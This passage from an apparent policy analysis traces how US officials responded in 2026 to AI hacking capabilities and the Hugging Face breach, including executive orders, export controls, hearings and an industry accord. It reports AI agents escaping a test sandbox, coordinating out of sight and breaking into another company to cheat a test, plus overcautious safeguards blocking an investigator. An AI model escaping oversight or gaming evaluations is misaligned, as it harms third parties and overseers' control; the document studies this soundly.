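On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A Trump adviser said Wiles was to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump told reporters he had "no idea" the meeting had taken place, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. If so, the warning had reached Wiles within ten days, but she had not thought it important enough to tell the president whom she was meeting about it.

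By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new AI models before they went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them. Then progress slowed. Leaders across the government were "spooked", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), but they disagreed about what to do, and Trump's summit in China was taking up time. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system.

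On 20 May the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the guests already in the air, it called off the signing. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser earlier in the year, had phoned the president that morning without telling the officials who had worked on the order. He reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Wiles and Bessent were blindsided and angry, according to Raw Story.

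Raw Story makes the cancelled order sound tougher than it was by saying it would have subjected models to extended government review. Under the leaked draft, companies could choose whether to take part. Those that did could give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other selected organisations received it. The draft also stated that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing.

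Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". He was objecting to C, the cost of acting, and did not say that Mythos was harmless. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted", so some people around him thought p was low. But Trump could have cancelled the order for the reason he gave even if he had agreed with Bessent about the danger.

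He was not simply following his political base either. Days before the cancelled ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to require testing of advanced models.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

Wiles and Bessent kept pressing, and on 2 June Trump signed a revised version in private. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly gives instructions to the government. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening the defences of military, intelligence and civilian computer systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up a voluntary clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could cooperate on finding and fixing software flaws.

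Under the order's rules for frontier models, officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage and helps defend government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can show the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release.

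*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the order is nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two and found only two notable changes. The government's period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary gained a role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks may have won the battle but "lost the war".

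Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*). The cut also made the scheme easier to run. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies recently released six models in three months. At that pace, officials would be examining about six models at a time under 90-day reviews and about two under 30-day reviews.

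For AI companies, the order is at level 3 on the response scale because participation is voluntary. Its terms are weaker than those of Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report their test results. But Biden was acting on warnings about models more powerful than any then known, while Trump's officials were responding to an existing model. The difference between the orders reflects how burdensome each president thought regulation was more than how frightened his officials were.

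### The export controls

Ten days after the signing, the same administration acted much more forcefully, imposing export controls that made Anthropic take down both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had released Fable, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards against misuse, on 9 June. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could get round the safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and had been asked for its opinion, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026). Senior officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed the controls.

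Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says that the controls effectively created a licensing regime, which Sacks had warned about. The licensing clause in Trump's order did not prevent this, because it meant only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials could still use their powers under other laws. Kingdon would expect a government that moves this fast to have the legal tool already, as this one did. The voluntary scheme was not due for another seven weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without a settled process, the White House would improvise a hurried response to a dangerous model.

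The controls were binding, so they count as level 4, and they briefly kept two of the country's most capable models off the market. But they mostly hurt Anthropic, a company the administration had been fighting since February, and it is hard to know whether officials would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The alarm also passed quickly. By 21 June Trump was saying that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" (PYMNTS's *White House Says Anthropic No Longer Security Threat* (2026)), and by 1 July the government had lifted the controls because the company had added safeguards. That day the Washington Examiner ran Crilly's *Security expert* (2026), in which a specialist dismissed Anthropic's warnings as pure hype.

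### Why a demonstration was enough

Within weeks, Mythos had moved senior officials further than years of briefings about AI, even though nobody had died and there was no report of a criminal using it to rob a bank. One likely reason is that it made a threat they already understood more dangerous. American officials have worried for years about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese government hackers who break into power, water and transport networks so that they can disrupt them in a war. Michael McCaul, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that the committee had been "briefed extensively" on the damage the model could do "in the wrong hands", and that China was three to five months behind (Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

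Officials could also find out whether the claim was true, because the owner of a piece of software can test whether an exploit works. The British institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. The US Commerce Department had agreements to test new models before release, and the NSA employs many hackers. So the usual suspicion that an AI company is exaggerating to sell its product undermined the claim less than it normally would. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that models like Mythos had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but its report is weaker evidence than Mozilla's judgment because the company sells security products and gains when customers are frightened.

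Anthropic's refusal to sell the model was also evidence. Like the Soviet precautions that impressed William Casey in 1984, it involved a sacrifice, since Anthropic was giving up sales and handing out credits. The analogy is imperfect, because announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of attention to the company. Outside confirmation probably did more than the refusal to raise the likelihood ratio from about two to something closer to ten, at least for the claim that AI could now break into important systems.

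The officials who pushed hardest also had something to lose. Bessent would have to deal with a banking panic, although he doesn't oversee AI testing. He heard about the danger from bankers, whom he already trusted and who had no AI model to sell. When he took the worry to Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, she was receptive.

Responsibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Cairncross was responsible for cybersecurity and his critics still thought he lacked urgency. But those critics were Bessent and his allies, and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, so the dispute may have been as much about who should be in charge as about the danger. Some also wanted action for reasons other than fear. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some agencies mainly wanted to use Mythos on their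 own networks and complained that the White House had not told them how to get access.

Even Wiles and Bessent wanted fairly little. Sources in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* placed them "on the fence" rather than in the group of officials who were more afraid of AI, because the framework they favoured let companies decide how much to tell the government. Their shift from doing nothing to supporting a modest measure is weak evidence that they expected a catastrophe.

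### Whether the worry spread to loss of control

Anthropic had also published a report on whether Mythos might itself act against the company. It covered cases where an AI system uses its access inside an organisation to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic was already using Mythos heavily for coding. It did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals".

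The administration's policy addressed hacking but not this question. The order's test for a covered frontier model measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers would not qualify. The order's stated aim is to protect systems against "external threats", and it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) mentions that the models can carry out complex operations "with minimal human input", but presents this as a reason to fear cyberattacks.

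The officials' reaction may have been reasonable. Mythos demonstrated what an AI system can do, not what it will do without permission. Learning that a model can break into banks should make someone much more worried about criminals and hostile states. It should also make them somewhat more worried about loss of control, since an AI that escaped its operators would need those skills, but the demonstration gives little reason to think that an AI would try to escape. Testing whether it would try is also harder than checking whether an exploit works.

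The concern also spread to other kinds of misuse. According to Raw Story, White House discussions touched on AI's potential to help someone make biological weapons, and health officials took part. This concern was a little broader than that of the policymakers Segerie met, who had been interested only in cyberattacks.

The two dangers can also call for opposite responses. Giving the best models to as many defenders as possible makes sense against foreign hackers, and the order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. But if the model itself is the threat, each of those networks is another place where it could do harm. Following the order could therefore leave the country more exposed to the danger Anthropic had described in its second report. According to the Journal, officials' fears of models operating outside human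 control grew in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

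## The Hugging Face breach and the incidents that went unheeded

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems and obtained some internal datasets and several credentials. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the whole attack to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The company did not know which model powered the agent, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement.

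Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never planned to release. To measure the most they could do, it ran them with weaker safeguards inside an isolated test environment. The models got out onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

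Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped investigate the breach, later told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The motive was fairly mundane. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the marking software would check how they had got it, so they carried on for days without improving their scores. Some agents refused to take part.

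OpenAI was slow to notice the breach. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", which may be literally true but omits that Hugging Face found it first.

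The breach only partly fits the definition of a loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. If the IST survey's question about AI operating outside human control is read loosely, AI was already doing so when the survey closed in mid-July.

### The official response, from monitoring to subpoenas

On 23 July a White House official said Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Two House members, one from each party, had a bill ready within days.

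Two letters to OpenAI became public on 3 August. In the first, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time, and they also worried that safeguards can hinder defenders (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead. An official could therefore conclude from the same incident either that AI models need stronger safeguards or that the existing ones are too blunt.

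The second letter, from fifteen Republican state attorneys general, was much angrier. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). No court had ordered OpenAI to stop, so it was free to refuse. Three weeks later Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the breach an "AI lab leak" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

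On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI. Members of the same group also wrote to Anthropic, which had found three cases of its models breaking out of tests and into other organisations' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Both companies replied, but on 2 September Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that neither had been open enough and that OpenAI had not released the logs.

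In its full report, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October. The last was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", as quoted in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Hawley called it "reckless" to have continued the test after staff knew that agents had gone rogue. According to Axios, he also cited three Anthropic researchers who had said that week that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

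Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI the same day (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 messages that agents had left on an abandoned German website, and whether it had restricted the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which reportedly covered only one week of data. He also asked why OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, a model it admitted was harder to monitor.

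Hawley and Blumenthal already believed in the danger, since they had introduced a bill on loss of control. The breach gave them a reason to demand documents, but the demand is not evidence that they changed their minds. The attorneys general are a better test of whether the breach changed minds, because most of them had no such record. Iowa's Brenna Bird said that "the AI weaponized itself, which is extremely scary", according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office. Still, her complaint was mostly that a company had run a test badly, and someone could make that complaint without believing that AI could end civilisation.

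### The Senate hearing and China

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify. Much of the discussion was about who should pay when an AI agent does damage. Hawley argued for an ordinary principle of American law, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said negligence and product-liability law might already cover some cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof of intent. Ohm suggested strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

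None of the senators Liu quotes denied the danger, but they disagreed about whether the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because limits that China did not share could put America at a disadvantage. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

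In terms of the decision rule, this argument was more about r than p. If Gallego is right that the Chinese government has its own reasons to restrain AI agents, r is higher than Peters and Ernst feared. The hearing did not settle the question, and the disagreement did not follow party lines.

### The FTC's probe

Also on 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks. The investigation may not have resulted from the breach. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. An FTC spokesperson said only that it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

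The breach may later have shaped the investigation. Axios reported that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands on 14 October, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, because its power in this area covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers.

According to Walker, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that AI firms were trying to panic Americans into supporting regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. He has also said that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe. Because he holds both views, the FTC's probe shows little about whether he expects a catastrophe, even though it is one of the most forceful federal inquiries.

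### Questions but few rules

Nearly all of this belongs at level 2 on the response scale. The subpoenas were compulsory, but they only required companies to hand over information. On 9 September Axios reported that Congress had passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, what counts as an incident or who should investigate. Some states had reporting laws, but they did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. Even before the breach, the European Union's AI Act required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The United States, where both companies are based, had to ask for information in individual letters.

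The administration had some reasons for avoiding detailed rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference in August that an overly prescriptive regime could be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CIO Dive (2026). He wanted a flexible structure in which industry and government share information. The risk of obsolescence is a fair objection to technical standards for how a company must isolate a model, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report when a model has broken into somebody else's computers, because that duty would not go out of date. In October the White House announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately, though it was responding to a different incident, involving Anthropic.

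Congress also has a poor record of turning inquiries into laws. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little about it.

OpenAI placed more limits on itself than any government did. It paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and, in late September, halted the release of a new model that had done badly in safety tests. These steps delayed its work and cost it money, but they were voluntary and OpenAI could reverse them at any time.

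### Three incidents that changed little

Some people found the reaction to the breach puzzling because plenty of warnings had preceded it. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter essay from early August, lists several incidents since November 2025 that had already shown much of what surprised officials in July.

The first was a hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. A Chinese state group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. The report made front pages. In Washington the main response was a joint hearing of two House subcommittees in December, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Some of the written testimony was about how Google protects its Gemini models from manipulation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

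Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The details came from small security firms, and Anthropic never published a dedicated report on the case like the one it wrote in November. In a related attack on a water utility in Monterrey, the hackers had not planned to target the physical equipment until Claude pointed them to it. That attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

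On 1 July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation called JadePuffer, which it said was the first documented attacker to run on AI from start to finish. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. JadePuffer's operators are still at large, and the report attracted almost no attention outside the specialist security press.

| Incident | Harm | AI autonomy | Who announced it | What American officials did |
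|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked campaign, reported November 2025 | Several successful intrusions | 80–90% of the work | Anthropic | Held one shared House hearing |
| Mexican government records, December 2025 to February 2026 | Hundreds of millions of records stolen | About 75% of the work | Small security firms | Little, until a witness described the related water utility attack to the Senate in September |
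| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | Ransomware; total damage unclear | Start to finish | Sysdig | Nothing notable |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some internal data and credentials taken | Start to finish, with no human attacker | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Sent letters and subpoenas, held a Senate hearing |

The contrast was weaker when Digital Spirits published the essay than it later became. Officials had so far responded to the Hugging Face breach with a few letters and a proposed bill, and a hearing is arguably a more serious step than a letter asking for a briefing. The House cybersecurity subcommittee took part in both responses. Official interest in the Hugging Face breach, however, kept growing for almost three months.

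The table also covers only American officials. Nobody would expect Congress to lead the response to a theft from the Mexican tax authority, and the essay does not discuss what Mexico's own government did.

### Whether the story and the teller made the difference

Digital Spirits suggests that the July breach got people's attention, when earlier incidents hadn't, because it made a very good story and because the companies that told it had authority and stressed that it mattered. The essay contrasts the breach with an incident that Anthropic disclosed in April, deep in the 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model escaped its test environment and posted on public websites.

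There is decent evidence for the first reason. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page technical report to a "sci-fi novel", and readers of the company's first announcement compared the breach to a *Terminator* film. Officials repeated the most dramatic parts. The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" its model and mentioned an agent that had left escape instructions for future versions of itself. Blumenthal described agents planning to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. But a good story can't be enough. The story of Chinese spies using an American company's AI against other countries was also a good one, and it faded within weeks.

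The second reason, the authority of whoever reports the incident, is a weaker explanation. Anthropic announced the November campaign prominently, but by the essay's own account the urgency was gone in less than a month. In July, officials didn't treat OpenAI as an authority. Hawley accused it of redacting important details, and Bird said it had played down the breach. Much of what the attorneys general cited came from reporters and Hugging Face.

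OpenAI's role may also have mattered because the company was admitting its own failure. It had filed to go public the month before, so it had good reasons not to announce that it had lost track of its own models. Like Anthropic's refusal to sell Mythos, the admission was easier to believe because it went against the company's commercial interests. It also showed how well OpenAI's models could hack, but it probably hurt the company more than it helped.

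Severity is a rival explanation, as the essay partly concedes in a footnote. OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw, which made the breach more serious than Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic, another leading company, gave a similar account within about ten days, but the House subcommittee and the attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI. Severity could explain the difference, but so could OpenAI disclosing first.

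However, this explanation fails if severity means damage. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, whereas the Mexican thefts exposed the private details of a large part of Mexico's population. Officials responded much more strongly to the Hugging Face breach, although it did less harm. They seem to have cared more about what the AI had done without instructions than about the damage.

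This was reasonable, and it is the main weakness in the essay's claim that little about the breach was new. A human attacker chose the targets in the November campaign and the Mexican thefts, and criminals presumably launched JadePuffer. Those cases should worry an official about misuse. Mythos escaped in April but only posted on websites. The July breach was the first widely reported case in which AI agents left their developer's control and then broke into another company. It is much better evidence that AI systems may escape human control than another AI-assisted theft would be.

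Another possible explanation is that officials had been growing more concerned since the spring, and the breach only triggered their response. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that both companies briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in April. The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on AI and critical infrastructure in early June. Later that month, news broke that several states were investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). These events probably made officials quicker to react, but they can't be the whole explanation, because officials ignored JadePuffer when it appeared on 1 July, even though they were just as primed then.

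The third rival explanation is that OpenAI was a clear culprit. A senator could send 16 questions to OpenAI, but he could not send them to Chinese intelligence or subpoena an anonymous ransomware gang. Nearly every inquiry was a demand to a named company, and much of the Senate hearing was about liability. Having a clear culprit explains the form of the response better than anything else on the list. It explains the strength less well, since officials could have pressed Anthropic about how spies had been able to use its product.

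The five days between the two companies' announcements are the closest thing to an experiment. Hugging Face had already attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first of its kind. The first recorded White House comment came two days after OpenAI named itself. The damage hadn't changed, so it can't explain the new response. But the gap contained only two full working days, and OpenAI changed several things at once when it identified itself as the culprit, admitted its role, made the story stranger and showed that no human had ordered the attack.

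There are too few cases to separate these explanations cleanly. The two that fit the pattern best are that the breach had no human attacker and that an American company could be held accountable. The story also helped, and because concern had already built up, officials had people to call and questions to ask. The breach also renewed attention to the earlier attack on the Mexican water utility. A security executive told the Senate about that attack in September, though his firm had described it in a report in May.

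Digital Spirits concludes that warning shots are "engineered, human creations" and that people should get better at presenting them. The advice is partly right, since officials cannot respond to an incident described in a document they will never read. But it could backfire. Ferguson already thinks that AI companies are trying to frighten the public for their own benefit, and he would trust a warning even less if he knew that someone had designed it to alarm him.

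A duty to report would partly solve this problem, because officials can't dismiss a report as publicity if the company had to file it. Officials would also learn about incidents that companies would rather keep quiet. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that from the outside the breach felt like a big warning shot, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

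## From "hoax" to a White House accord: September to December 2026

By September 2026 some heads of AI companies were asking for slower AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Russell had reported that Amodei and Hassabis wanted to stop, but only if everyone else did. By calling publicly for a slower pace, they were in effect asking governments to get everyone else to stop.

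President Trump responded on Monday 14 September in a burst of posts on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" and everything else bad about it "is a HOAX", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). He likened the fear to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". Vice President JD Vance suggested that the companies had a hidden reason for wanting the government to rein them in.

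Taken alone, the posts are clearly level 0 on the response scale. But on the same morning, CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026) reported that leaders of both parties were promising to look harder at the dangers of AI.

Trump's cabinet was divided too, according to Raw Story's summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not want the federal government to interfere. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic because it would not drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

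These positions don't reliably predict what the same people do. Lutnick, the supposed opponent of intervention, had imposed the toughest federal measure of the year in June, when he put export controls on two Anthropic models. Hegseth's dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, and someone could agree with him whether they thought the technology very dangerous or quite harmless.

### Fifteen days in September

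Six days after Trump's posts, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without any live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Pausing for eleven days sets a company back against its competitors, so the pause is decent evidence that OpenAI's managers thought something was wrong, despite Trump's posts.

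OpenAI said in September that its models might have targeted American government websites, the news site Nextgov reported. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

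The news broke during a speech by Altman at OpenAI's developer conference. That same day, the heads of several other AI companies met with Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the resulting one-page pact, which Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. The signatories were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

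The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, but Trump doesn't seem to have taken anything back. Earlier on the day of the signing he promised not to "stifle" the technology, and at the signing he praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

### What the companies promised

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits.

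| Layer | What the company should do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; make sure models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, and which results are too dangerous |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How much power the team has |
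| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess independently whether the controls work | Whom to hire, and against what standard |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors; make sure that problems get fixed | What to do about a bad report |

This is roughly how a large public company checks its accounts, except that accountants work to standards their clients did not write. Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. A developer could pass with weak controls if they worked as designed. The companies did agree to meet regularly to write shared standards, and the audits will be much more useful if those standards are strict.

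None of the four layers commits a company to stop training a model or to keep one off the market. The companies' Seoul promises of 2024 did, so the accord is weaker in that respect. It is stronger in calling for an outside auditor and for directors who have to read the results.

The accord also does nothing about the pace of AI development, although the executives had asked for action on it. According to Basu, its terms amount to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and telling companies to "police yourselves". A promise to audit itself doesn't help a company much in a prisoner's dilemma, because its rivals can audit themselves and still go as fast as they like. Trump didn't try to slow rivals abroad either. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even after progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

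The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It might still have some force. The FTC can pursue businesses that deceive consumers, which could conceivably include a company that publicly promised an audit and never held one, though nobody has tried this. The export controls in June had also shown what the administration could do to a company under existing laws, so companies might keep their voluntary promises for fear of how it would respond if they broke them.

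The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and that they would carry them out regardless. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", and described it as something "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The executives disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, so a text that all of them could sign on the same afternoon was unlikely to require much of any of them.

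### A new name for AI

The "super intelligence" in the accord's title just means AI. On 29 September Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said he was inaugurating "the Era of Super Intelligence", and he asked Congress to write the term into law. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

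Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something much narrower, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. The people most worried about catastrophe use that meaning in their campaigns, including the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. An American official who knows only the new federal usage could read that call as a demand to ban all AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain to readers of *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

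The change also undermines word counts as a measure of concern, which Segerie tried on submissions to the UN. The same count in federal documents would now mostly show which agencies had obeyed the order. There is no sign that Trump intended this. He seems to have wanted a grander name for a technology he is proud of. Renaming AI does not move a government up or down the response scale.

### The task force and its deadlines

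In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the government's approach to AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into regulation, is one of three vice chairs.

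The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" of such incidents would "not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another vice chair, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

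The members did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg. They commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The third subject was new, because the June order had dealt with models only as tools for hackers and officials now, four months later, wanted advice on whether developers can control their own models.

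The accord set no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaced it on the list.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
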